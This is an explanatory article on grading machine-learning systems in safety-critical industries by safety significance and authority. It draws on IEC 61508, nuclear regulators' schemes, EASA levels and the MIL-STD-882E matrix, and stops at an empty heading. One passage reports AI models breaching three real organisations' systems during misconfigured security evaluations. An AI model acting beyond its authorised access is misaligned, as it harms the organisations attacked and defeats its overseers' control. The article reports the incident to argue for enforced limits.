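# Machine learning in safety-critical systems: grading its authority by safety significance

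## Safety significance and how industries grade it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Examples include a nuclear reactor's protection system, an airliner's flight controls, an infusion pump and the emergency shutdown system of a chemical works. Engineers have tried out machine learning, which fits a program's behaviour to data, around such systems. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish radiation safety authority, traces nuclear examples back to the 1990s. The uses it lists include spotting failing equipment from sensor data and helping operators through abnormal conditions.

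Proposing to put such a program into service raises two questions. The first is how safety-significant it is, meaning how much harm could follow, directly or indirectly, if a function fails or misbehaves. The second is how much authority it should have, meaning what it may and can do without a person's prior approval. This section starts with significance because industries that run dangerous equipment had ways of grading it long before they were offered trained models.

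### Demands and failures in a small plant

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a reactor gives off heat, and a cooling loop (a thermometer, a controller and a valve on the coolant line) holds the reactor at 80 °C. If it gets much too hot, the heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat and can burst the vessel. So the plant has a second system, the trip, with its own thermometer and valve. The trip shuts the reactor down at 100 °C by cutting off the feed.

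The trip carries out a safety function. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines this as a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" in respect of a specific hazardous event (Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). Here the safe state is a vessel with no feed, cooling down. Some equipment, as Rausand notes in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, stays safe only while something controls it continuously. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot be made safe by switching it off.

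The cooling loop, by contrast, is a basic process control system. IEC (2003) defines this kind of system in IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, as one that keeps the plant running as intended and performs no safety function with a claimed reliability. Systems are classified by the job they do, whatever their hardware. According to the introductory *IEC61508 Guide*, control equipment that carries out a safety function is itself a safety-related system.

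A demand is an event in which the trip has to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the trip does not work when one occurs. Severity is how bad the resulting harm is, and risk combines severity with the frequency of the harmful event (IEC, 2022). Suppose the loop loses control of the temperature once in ten years, and the company and its regulator will accept a burst vessel no more than once in 2,000 years. The highest acceptable probability of failure on demand is the tolerable hazard rate divided by the demand rate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* sets out. Here that is 0.0005 a year divided by 0.1 a year, or 0.005, so the trip can fail no more than one demand in 200.

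All of this assumes independent protection, meaning a safety system that does not share the failure causes of the system it guards against. Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if engineers can demonstrate that no common cause could disable it together with another layer they rely on. Independence is easy to lose by accident. Suppose the trip reads the loop's thermometer to save money, and a stuck thermometer causes one in ten of the loop's failures. When the thermometer sticks, the controller and the trip both receive a steady 80 °C while the vessel heats up. This happens about once a century and the trip never stops it, so the vessel bursts at a rate of roughly 0.01 a year, twenty times the target, even though neither device has become less reliable on its own.

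### The scales

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Rausand reproduces the numerical bands:

| Level | Function that acts on rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
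| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The plant's trip, at 0.005, needs SIL 2. It belongs in the left-hand column because demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the operator tests the trip. The right-hand column is for functions that work so often that a failure rate makes more sense than a chance of failure per demand. In the extreme case, which IEC calls continuous mode, a dangerous failure creates a potential hazard even if nothing else goes wrong. A year has 8,760 hours, so one dangerous failure in a million hours is about one in 114 years of running.

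The bands cover the complete function, from sensor through logic to valve. If a trained model took over the trip's logic, its probability of failure would have to fit within the part of the 0.005 not already taken up by the thermometer and the valve. The level a plant needs comes from its own risk assessment, not from either standard.

Civil aviation starts from the effect of a failure on the aircraft. Its design assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, for failures with no effect on safety. Under the nuclear industry's international standards, designers first put each function into a category: A for functions with the principal part in preventing or limiting an accident, B for those that complement them, and C for those with an auxiliary or indirect part. They then assign the system that performs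 the function to a class from 1 to 3, with the strictest rules for class 1. National schemes vary, and the United States mainly separates safety-related equipment from the rest. Car makers use levels that weigh the severity of the injury, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avert it. These run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest, which reverses the aviation order. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a reliability target for a protective function, while an aviation level starts from the consequence of failure, so a level on one scale does not translate directly into a level on the other.

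They share a principle that the nuclear industry calls the graded approach. The worse the possible outcome, the more assurance a system needs, where assurance means the evidence and argument that it is safe enough for its use. A hardware rule in IEC 61508, which Rausand tabulates, is an example. If between 90 and 99 per cent of a complex subsystem's random hardware failures are either harmless or caught by self-tests, a single channel can support SIL 2 at most. For the same subsystem, SIL 3 requires enough redundancy to survive one fault, and SIL 4 enough to survive two. If fewer than 60 per cent of failures are harmless or caught, a single channel does not qualify for any level.

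### What a trained model is

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that someone wrote out. To build one for the plant, engineers might collect two years of records of feed rate, coolant flow, coolant temperature and vessel temperature. They choose a type of model, perhaps a neural network, which is in effect a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure feeds in the readings for one moment, compares the model's output with the vessel temperature ten minutes later, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors stop falling. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, classes this as supervised learning because each input comes with the expected output. The engineers then test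 the model on independent data not used in training.

After that they can freeze the model, fixing its parameters while it is in service, or let it keep learning from new data. A model that keeps learning can adapt as the plant ages, but whoever vouches for it must show that every possible change to it is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. A frozen model can become less accurate as the plant changes. Scale builds up in the cooling pipes, a supplier changes the feedstock, and the old records no longer describe the vessel. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), suggest automated monitoring for this drift. Retraining can correct the drift but requires repeating all the tests.

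The harder problem is that engineers have no complete specification to check the model against. A rule such as "If the temperature reaches 100 °C, close the feed valve" covers every case, and an inspector can compare the program with it line by line, but nobody can write such a rule for the forecast. If engineers had a rule that gave the right answer for every combination of readings, they could probably program it and do without the model. The consultancy Adelard makes this argument and therefore treats the training data as the real specification. If the records contain hardly any failing coolant pumps, the specification has a gap in the conditions that lead to demands on the trip.

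A temperature forecast is easier to check than a judgement about an image, because the true temperature is known ten minutes later. But it can be checked only after the event, and only for conditions the plant has met. Errors are also harder to fix than in ordinary code, where a programmer can correct the wrong line. Retraining a model to remove one error can change its answers everywhere, including where they were right.

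AI components are hard to grade on scales that consist of probabilities. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. A claim in the stricter bands also requires a very large number of trouble-free tests. The general standard, IEC 61508, is only now being extended to AI. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects its successor in early 2027. Voting on the first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is due to close on 13 November 2026. The revision sorts software into three technology classes, which range, broadly, from software that existing safety methods can handle to software for which no adequate methods exist. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft scope for comment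 under the same title. In that draft, the standard applies to class I without additions and to class II only together with extra requirements from a separate specification. For class III, the draft includes the hardware that runs the software but makes no such provision for the software itself.

### One model in five roles

Suppose the plant's engineers have one frozen model that forecasts the vessel temperature ten minutes ahead. They could connect it in five places, each giving it more to do than the last.

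| Role | What the forecast does | What still guards against a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Appears on a screen beside the measured temperature | The operator, the loop and the trip |
| Recommended setpoint | Suggests a new target temperature, which the operator enters or ignores | The operator, the loop and the trip |
| Setpoint changes within limits | Moves the target by itself between 76 and 84 °C | The limits, the loop and the trip |
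| Full control of the loop | Works the coolant valve | The trip |
| Shutdown trip | Decides when to cut off the feed | Nothing automatic |

Suppose a coolant pump starts to fail and the vessel is heading for 95 °C or higher, but the model forecasts 80 °C. If the forecast is only displayed, it may reassure an operator who would otherwise have checked the pump, but the ordinary controller still opens the valve as the measured temperature rises. If the model recommends the setpoint or sets it automatically, the forecast leaves the target unchanged, and the controller again does what it can. If the model fully controls the loop, the valve does not move, the temperature reaches 100 °C and the trip acts, which counts as one demand on the trip. If the trip itself relies on the model, it does not act, and the vessel passes 100 °C with its feed still running.

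The technology and the error are the same in every role, but their safety significance differs. It increases most at the last role, where a mistake is a failure of the safety function rather than a demand on it. In the fourth role, the loop needs no SIL as long as the trip is independent. However, the trip's allowance of one failure in 200 demands assumes that the loop loses control once in ten years, and with the model working the valve, that assumption now depends on the model.

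Comparing a thermometer reading with 100 °C does not require a model. The three regulators point out that engineering standards call for technology as simple as possible, so that people can analyse and understand how it fails. The only argument for using a model in the trip would be that its forecast can shut the reactor down earlier than a threshold can. A forecast can also shut the reactor down when there is no need. Rausand lists avoiding such spurious trips as a main duty of a safety system, along with responding to real demands.

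### Significance at one remove

A spurious trip may affect safety as well as revenue. The three regulators give an example from the turbine side of a nuclear station, away from the reactor's safety systems. An AI system analyses maintenance data and determines whether the operator can drop some maintenance items. The reduced maintenance makes spurious turbine trips more likely. These cause reactor trips, each of which places a demand on the reactor's protection systems, and a key safety principle is that operators should not stress those systems unduly. The AI system does not operate any equipment, and each of its recommendations may look sensible on its own.

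Suppose a model reduces maintenance of the chemical plant's coolant pump, and the loop then loses control once a year instead of once in ten years. The trip still fails one demand in 200, so the vessel would burst once in 200 years on average, ten times as often as the company and its regulator agreed to accept. Meeting the target again would require a trip that fails no more than one demand in 2,000, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

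A model can also affect a safety function before the plant runs. Egawa and Mariani describe three ways AI can relate to a safety function: it can be part of the function, it can control equipment that a conventional safety function guards, or engineers can use it to design the function. The table above does not cover the third. If the engineers had used their forecasting model at a desk to choose the trip threshold, and it understated how fast the reaction speeds up, they might have chosen 100 °C when the highest safe threshold was 92 °C. The trip would then work as designed but act too late, as would every other trip whose threshold came from the same model. The three regulators therefore ask whether such a tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means.

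## What advisory, supervisory and autonomous authority mean

The five roles for the chemical plant's forecasting model differ in authority as well as safety significance. Three levels of authority are enough to cover these roles.

With advisory authority, a system informs or recommends, and a person must act before anything changes in the plant, vehicle or patient. With supervisory authority, the system acts by itself within preset limits while a person watches and can overrule it. With autonomous authority, the system acts and nobody expects a person to intervene in time.

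One specific action is a more reliable guide to a system's level of authority than the supplier's label, because suppliers can call almost any system with a screen "decision support". The questions to ask about that action are what happens if the person does nothing, whether the person can check the output before it takes effect, and whether the person can undo the action.

### Three tests

Suppose the plant's operator leaves the control room for ten minutes. A model with advisory authority can only recommend a new setpoint, so the target stays at 80 °C while the operator is away. A model that can change the target itself continues to do so, so its authority is supervisory or autonomous. This test doesn't depend on how sophisticated the model is. Leaving the target unchanged isn't necessarily safe, though, because a wrong forecast may be hiding a failing coolant pump.

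Checking a model's output takes time and information that does not come from the model. The true temperature arrives too late, but the operator can check whether the forecast is plausible given the coolant flow. According to Adelard, advice is harder to check than information because the operator also has to understand the reasons for it. Checking outputs also matters for software that is not installed on an aircraft. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but should have one if people rely on its outputs without that check.

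An operator can move a temperature target from 84 °C back to 80 °C, but can't take back a dose of chemical that kills the reaction and ruins the batch. Even a reversible action has to be undone in time. Suppose the model controls the coolant valve, an alarm sounds at 84 °C, the trip acts at 100 °C, and the operator needs five minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and take over. If the vessel warms by 2 °C a minute, the operator has eight minutes, so the model's authority is supervisory. If it warms by 5 °C a minute, the trip acts after a little over three minutes, before the operator has taken over, so the model's authority is autonomous even though the override switch is the same. A single product can therefore have different authority over different actions, or over the same action on different days.

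### From one ladder to four stages

Grading authority in levels goes back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a task. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 one suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

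The most important step is from level 5 to level 6, because a system at level 6 no longer waits for approval and will act unless a person vetoes the action. Levels 1 to 5 are advisory. Level 6 is supervisory if the veto period is long enough to use, and level 7 is supervisory if the person can still reverse the action after being told of it. Above level 7, it is hard to describe anyone as supervising, since a person who does not know about an action cannot overrule it.

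The plant's forecast display does not fit anywhere on the scale. It automates a lot of analysis, so it is not "no help", but it offers no options and takes no action, so it is not at any of the higher levels either. A single scale can only describe systems in which more automation means less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues had expected.

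In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the ladder with four classes of function, each of which designers can automate to a low or high degree. The classes are acquiring information (sensing and recording it), analysing it (inference, including prediction), deciding (selecting among alternatives) and acting (carrying out the choice). The forecast display is highly automated in the first two classes and not at all in the others. The ordinary trip senses and acts automatically, does almost no analysis, and follows a decision that engineers made years earlier. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a degree for each class deliberately, because automation changes people's work and can give them new coordination tasks.

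*Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities (Cybersecurity Licensing Activities)*, by Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues on the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a similar split for a security robot. In its hypothetical example, the robot on patrol passes an unlocked cabinet that may hold digital equipment critical to the plant. The paper divides the robot's job using the US military strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In a version with little autonomy, plant staff notice the open door on the video feed and tell the robot what else to film. In a more autonomous version, the robot detects the open door and hands control to staff. In the most autonomous version, it interrupts its patrol, takes more pictures and determines whether the cabinet holds critical equipment. Even a robot with a great deal of freedom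 to observe has very little authority to act, because in every version the only physical action it can take is locking the cabinet, and people do anything that touches the equipment inside.

### Three regulators' scales

Regulators went back to single scales, probably because it is easier to attach requirements to one label than to four. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 has five levels, which the NRC calls notional. Adelard's report for the UK nuclear regulator has four, divided between systems that take no action and systems that do. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning has six.

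| Authority | NRC | Adelard, for the UK regulator | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, AI not used | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Advisory, informing | 1, insight: uses that would not affect plant safety, security or control | Information: the operator interprets it | 1A: supports gathering and analysing information |
| Advisory, recommending | 2, collaboration: a person vets and carries out recommendations that could affect the plant | Advice: operators must actively accept a suggestion | 1B: supports the user's decision |
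| Advisory or supervisory | No equivalent | No equivalent | 2A: acts automatically, and the user can cross-check every decision |
| Supervisory | 3, operation: the machine decides and acts with human oversight | Limited control: small actions within limits, which an operator can veto | 2B: takes some decisions itself, and the user can intervene in every action |
| Supervisory or autonomous | No equivalent | No equivalent | 3A: acts by itself, and the user can override it upon an alert |
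| Autonomous | 4, fully autonomous: no reliance on human intervention or oversight | Full autonomy: plans complex sequences of actions, with limited oversight | 3B: no user takes part |

The European scheme is still developing. The 2024 paper gives guidance for levels 1 and 2 only. EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper that explores level 3, where the user is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August 2026. By September the agency was also describing a level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information without a direct user and has no link to a decision.

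The three scales separate their levels by different criteria, which the table does not fully show. The NRC distinguishes level 1 from level 2 by how much harm could follow as well as by who acts. Combining these levels with a separate measure of safety significance therefore counts significance twice. A forecast that influences reactor operators but recommends nothing does not quite fit level 1 or level 2.

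Adelard separates its two upper levels by how much the system can do. Limited control means simple decisions, such as working one actuator or changing one parameter up to a preset limit. Full autonomy means planning across several interdependent systems. If the forecasting model became the plant's trip, it would seem to fit limited control, because it would make one decision and close one valve. Its authority would still be autonomous, because no operator could veto a shutdown that takes a second. Adelard accepts that systems may not fit a single category. Scope matters because engineers can list the ways one output can go wrong, such as a value that is too high or too low, but are unlikely to be able to list every sequence of actions that a planning system might choose.

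Level 2A of the European scale is difficult to classify because it covers two arrangements. In one, the pilot chooses an approach and the system then configures the aircraft for it. In the other, the system continues with an automatic landing at the height where a crew must choose between landing and going around, though the pilot can overrule it. If the pilot does nothing, the first system takes no action and the second continues the landing, so the first has advisory authority and the second has supervisory authority.

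EASA also classifies a system once, by the highest level its full capability reaches, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. If the chemical plant's model only advised during start-up but moved the target by itself in steady running, it would carry the higher level all the time. Kim and colleagues would instead grade each task separately, which is more precise but makes it possible to split a system into harmless-looking pieces. EASA warns against grading functions separately because some low-level functions are never meant to have a person overseeing them, and grading those alone would raise the system's level without cause.

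### Two meanings of "supervisory"

The word "supervisory" is ambiguous. The NRC describes its level 3 as machine decision-making "supervised by a human", but in control engineering a supervisory controller is a machine that directs other machines.

An example is the design in *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019) for a small experimental reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its bottom layer contains ordinary feedback loops. The layer above moves the reactor between operating modes, such as start-up and shutdown, using a finite state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The engineers call this kind of arrangement supervisory control, and it needs no human watcher. They reserved a top layer for more complex decision-making but had not yet decided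 how to build it.

Both meanings of "supervisory" can appear in one document. Kim and colleagues list "supervisory functions" that a highly autonomous control system performs for itself, such as detecting events and re-evaluating its goals. In a table a page later, operators give "supervisory commands" that the automation follows.

By day, the model in the chemical plant is supervisory in both senses, because it moves the loop's target between 76 and 84 °C while an operator watches. If the company stops staffing the control room after ten in the evening, the model is still a supervisory controller at night because it still directs the loop, but its authority has become autonomous even though its code is unchanged. Conversely, a model that works the coolant valve directly while an operator watches has supervisory authority but directs no other controller. Calling a model that directs another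 controller a "setpoint controller" avoids the confusion.

### Authority, automation and capability

The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. The NRC defines automation as acting on a specific task according to rules written in advance, as when a reactor protection system operates because a reading has passed its limit. It defines an autonomous system as one that learns when to act and what to do from training an algorithm on data. Kim and colleagues add that a fully autonomous system copes with uncertainty for long periods and compensates for its own failures.

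These definitions describe how a machine arrives at an action and what it can handle, but not whose approval it needs. The plant's ordinary trip is a simple automated device that compares one temperature with 100 °C, yet it has autonomous authority because it can shut the plant down without an operator's approval. A language model that answers engineers' questions about the plant may be much more capable and still have no authority, provided that nothing connects it to the controls.

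Authority, automation and capability often rise together because companies tend to give more freedom to systems that perform well. A system's performance is evidence about whether to give it authority, but deciding to do so is a separate step. The NRC treats less reliance on people as a reason for closer scrutiny.

### An alarm filter

A failing coolant pump can set off dozens of alarms within a minute. Suppose the plant's engineers install a trained model that hides the alarms it scores as unimportant but does not operate any valves. EASA would place the model at level 1A, which includes organising incoming information for the user, and Adelard would probably classify it as "information".

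The tests give a different result when the action is hiding an alarm. If the operator does nothing, the alarm stays hidden. The operator has not seen the alarm, so cannot check the filter's choice and can restore the alarm only by going to look for it. Adelard notes that an omission can be much harder to spot than an incorrect statement. So the filter has advisory authority over the plant but close to autonomous authority over what the operator knows about it.

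The harm from a filter hiding an alarm depends on which alarm it hides. If the company's safety argument counts on an operator responding to low coolant flow, a filter that hides that alarm removes a layer of protection without anyone's approval. The engineers could let the filter reorder alarms but never remove one. They could also keep it away from every alarm that the safety argument relies on.

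### A recommendation that executes unless vetoed

Now suppose the control screen shows a message that the target will rise to 83 °C in 30 seconds unless the operator cancels. This authority is at least supervisory, even if the manual calls the message a recommendation, because the target rises if the operator does nothing. Adelard draws the line in the same place. Under advice, operators must actively accept a suggestion, while under limited control they can intervene or veto.

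The NRC's guidelines for reviewing control rooms, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, make a related distinction between operation by consent and operation by exception. Under operation by consent, the automation performs a task when operators direct it to. Under operation by exception, it runs essentially by itself until specified circumstances arise, and operators must approve critical decisions. Automation that operates by exception therefore has supervisory authority over routine changes and advisory authority over critical ones. Kim and colleagues point out that the operating company has to define in advance which circumstances need a person.

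The countdown also has to be long enough for the operator to judge the action. If an operator needs two minutes to judge whether 83 °C is sensible, a 30-second veto is not a check. That may be tolerable for a change of 3 degrees, since the operator can put the target back. If the same countdown came before adding the chemical that kills the reaction, the operator could neither judge the action in time nor undo it, and the system's authority would in practice be autonomous.

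### An "advisory" that pilots must follow

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When it calculates that another aircraft will come dangerously close within about half a minute, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. This instruction is officially called a "resolution advisory". TCAS uses written rules rather than a trained model, but the same question of authority applies to it.

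If the pilots do nothing, the aircraft flies on as before, so by that test the instruction is advisory. International rules, however, tell pilots to follow it immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise. The equipment on the two aircraft coordinates its instructions so that one climbs and the other descends, which works only if both crews comply. Over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, the equipment instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb, but the second crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

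The pilots' job is therefore to carry out the instruction, and they judge it only in exceptional cases. Of the four classes of function, the machine senses, analyses and decides, and people act. The word "advisory" correctly describes the machine's authority over the action but is misleading about its authority over the decision. A safety assessor should treat a wrong instruction almost as seriously as a wrong movement of the controls, because the rule deliberately removes most of the human check. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the instruction itself while the crew watches. This changes the authority over the action from advisory to supervisory, but the change is smaller than it sounds because the pilots already had little discretion.

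The same thing would happen at the chemical company if a manager ordered operators to enter every recommended setpoint within a minute. The model would in effect set the targets, and the operators would only enter them. Advisory authority protects against a wrong recommendation only if people are free to refuse it and have the time and information to know when they should.

### Written and enforced authority

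These levels describe what a system is supposed to do, but what it can do depends on how engineers have connected it. Written authority is what procedures, manuals or instructions permit, and enforced authority is what the system can still do when it does not follow them or malfunctions.

EASA calls the boundary the allocation scheme, meaning all the tasks that a system could ever have access to. In its example, a system that manages altitude can access only the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot. The tasks it performs at a given moment are a smaller set within that boundary.

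Suppose the chemical plant's operating procedure limits the setpoint to between 76 and 84 °C. If nothing else enforces the limit and the model outputs 95, the setpoint becomes 95. Training the model to stay within the range is not much better, since an input unlike its training data may still produce 95. Engineers can enforce the limit with a few lines of ordinary code in the loop's controller, outside the model, that replace any higher value with 84 and any lower value with 76. An inspector can read that code, and a technician can test it by sending 95 and checking that the setpoint becomes 84.

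The controller should limit how fast the target can move as well as its range. A model that swung the target between 76 and 84 °C every minute would stay within the range but could set the cooling loop oscillating. Adelard warns that noise on an AI component's inputs can cause this sort of behaviour. It thinks external constraints like these are likely to be the only way to use a fully autonomous AI system where safety is at stake, unless methods for assuring AI improve significantly, and gives the example of a robot in an enclosed space.

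A system may be able to do more than its written authority allows, and this can go unnoticed until it does so. In a language-model agent, for example, a text-generating model chooses and runs computer commands in pursuit of a goal. In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. No one had authorised the attacks, but the configuration did not prevent them.

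A less dramatic version could easily happen in the plant. The computer that displays the forecast might have permission to write to the loop's controller because an engineer wanted to save work on a later upgrade. Every document would describe the model as advisory, but a single software fault could let it change the loop's target.

The system's design must also enforce the operator's authority. An override button that sends a stop command to the model's own software works only while that software is working, whereas a switch that disconnects the model and returns the control loop to its ordinary controller does not depend on the model.

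## Combining significance and authority into one grade

A grade is the class an assessor assigns to a use after judging both its safety significance and its authority. If authority alone set the grade, a model that dims the control-room lights by itself would need more checking than one that advises an operator when to shut the reactor down. Grading by significance alone would require as much checking for a screen showing the forecast temperature as for the reactor trip, because both concern a vessel that can burst. Grading schemes therefore usually use a table with one scale along each side, and the assessor reads the grade from the cell where the two meet.

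### The US military's matrix

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012) sets out the US Department of Defense's general method for equipment safety. It assesses most hazards with a risk matrix that combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Software has a separate matrix that replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be obtained from historical data.

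Severity has four categories. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, cause a permanent total disability, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost $1 million or more. A marginal one could keep someone off work for a day or cost $100,000 or more. A negligible one falls below all of these limits. The categories also have environmental criteria.

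Control has five categories, and a lower number means more autonomy. According to *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022), only the military standard uses this scale.

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls safety-significant hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and step in safely before an accident |
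| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must immediately take a predetermined action |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards in either case |
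| 4, influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety-significant information |

Crossing the two scales gives the software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
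| 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum safety work a development programme must do. At index 1, the programme analyses the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carries out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing. Index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have judged that the software does not affect safety.

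Software that only displays information can still reach index 1. If the chemical plant had no automatic trip and an operator had to press a shutdown button as soon as the model gave a warning, the model would have advisory authority but fall into control category 2. The model's index would be 1 because a burst vessel could kill someone. Pilots who must follow a collision-avoidance instruction are in much the same position.

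A programme manager may leave out the work for an index, but must then record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4. For index 1, the manager must then either pay for the work after all or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the high risk. A representative of the equipment's users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

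Programmes often do less work than the index requires. *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (Whitford, 2015), a consultant's briefing to a defence engineering conference, describes programmes that work out the index, label the relevant requirements as safety requirements and stop after testing those. Whitford judged this to be, at best, the work required for index 3, so functions with index 1 or 2 go forward with unexamined risks.

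The matrix dates from May 2012. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended version dated 27 September 2023 as current. In the briefing *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), describe amendments that require engineers to consider harm to civilians in military operations. None of the amendments they describe concerns the software tables. In a second briefing the same month, *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Pentagon had not yet decided whether to revise it or adopt a civilian standard instead.

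Trained models are one reason to revise the standard. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the US Army's aviation and missile safety office, Mutuel (2024) judged that current safety requirements were "likely not adapted" to systems containing AI and listed machine learning as a topic for a successor standard. The office had meanwhile begun to rewrite its own rules, including its criteria for severity and control authority.

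### The nuclear regulators' four regions

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a much simpler chart in their 2024 paper. It divides each scale in two:

| | Insight or collaboration: the model informs or recommends | Operation or full autonomy: the model decides, with or without a person watching |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |
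| Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |

The left-hand column of the chart combines levels 1 and 2 of the US regulator's scale of authority, at which a system advises, and the right-hand column combines levels 3 and 4, at which it acts. Combining the levels this way keeps the chart from counting significance twice.

In region one, developers may have more flexibility in how they deploy a system. In region two, people have less time to respond to a fault, and the operating company needs to maintain the model so that its performance does not degrade. Region three includes AI systems that help design or maintain safety systems. Someone can verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it, but needs a robust way to do so because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. The regulators add that if several reactors use the same AI system,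 one fault could affect all of them.

Region four includes control and protection algorithms that AI has optimised. A person might in principle be able to check their output, but perhaps not within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to limit the effects when it does not. A trained model that has to work properly needs much stronger evidence than one backed by an independent trip, but the chart puts both in the same region. The three regulators present the chart as one way to think about risk and make no claim about how to quantify it.

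### Whether anyone would notice a failure

The consultancy's second report for the UK regulator, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), builds on the four regions but uses two tables. Its first table covers authority alone:

| | Informative | Advisory | Limited control | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of deployment | Low | Low | Medium | High |

These are relative levels. An advisory system can still pose a high risk if it could mislead operators about critical operations.

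The other table covers the consequence of a failure, and adds whether monitoring equipment or a person would detect it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact on safety functions | Significant impact on safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A detectable failure is one that conventional monitors catch easily or that is obvious to a person, so somebody is likely to notice it when it happens or soon after. If the plant's model forecast a vessel temperature of 900 °C, a simple range check would reject the value. Undetectable failures include outputs that are plausible but wrong, such as a forecast of 80 °C while a coolant pump is failing. They are likely to go unnoticed until other equipment is affected. Adelard warns against assuming that an operator will intervene, because the operator may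 be unable to tell some wrong outputs from right ones.

Choosing the column can also be hard. An owner who claims that a system has no impact on safety functions needs a concrete argument that it cannot interfere with them. Even a system with no safety role can add risk through frequent failures or false alarms. Without a complete specification, it is less clear what counts as a failure of a trained model.

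The route map has no third table to combine the two ratings, so an assessor who finds medium risk by authority and low risk by consequence has to decide the overall grade.

### Medical software

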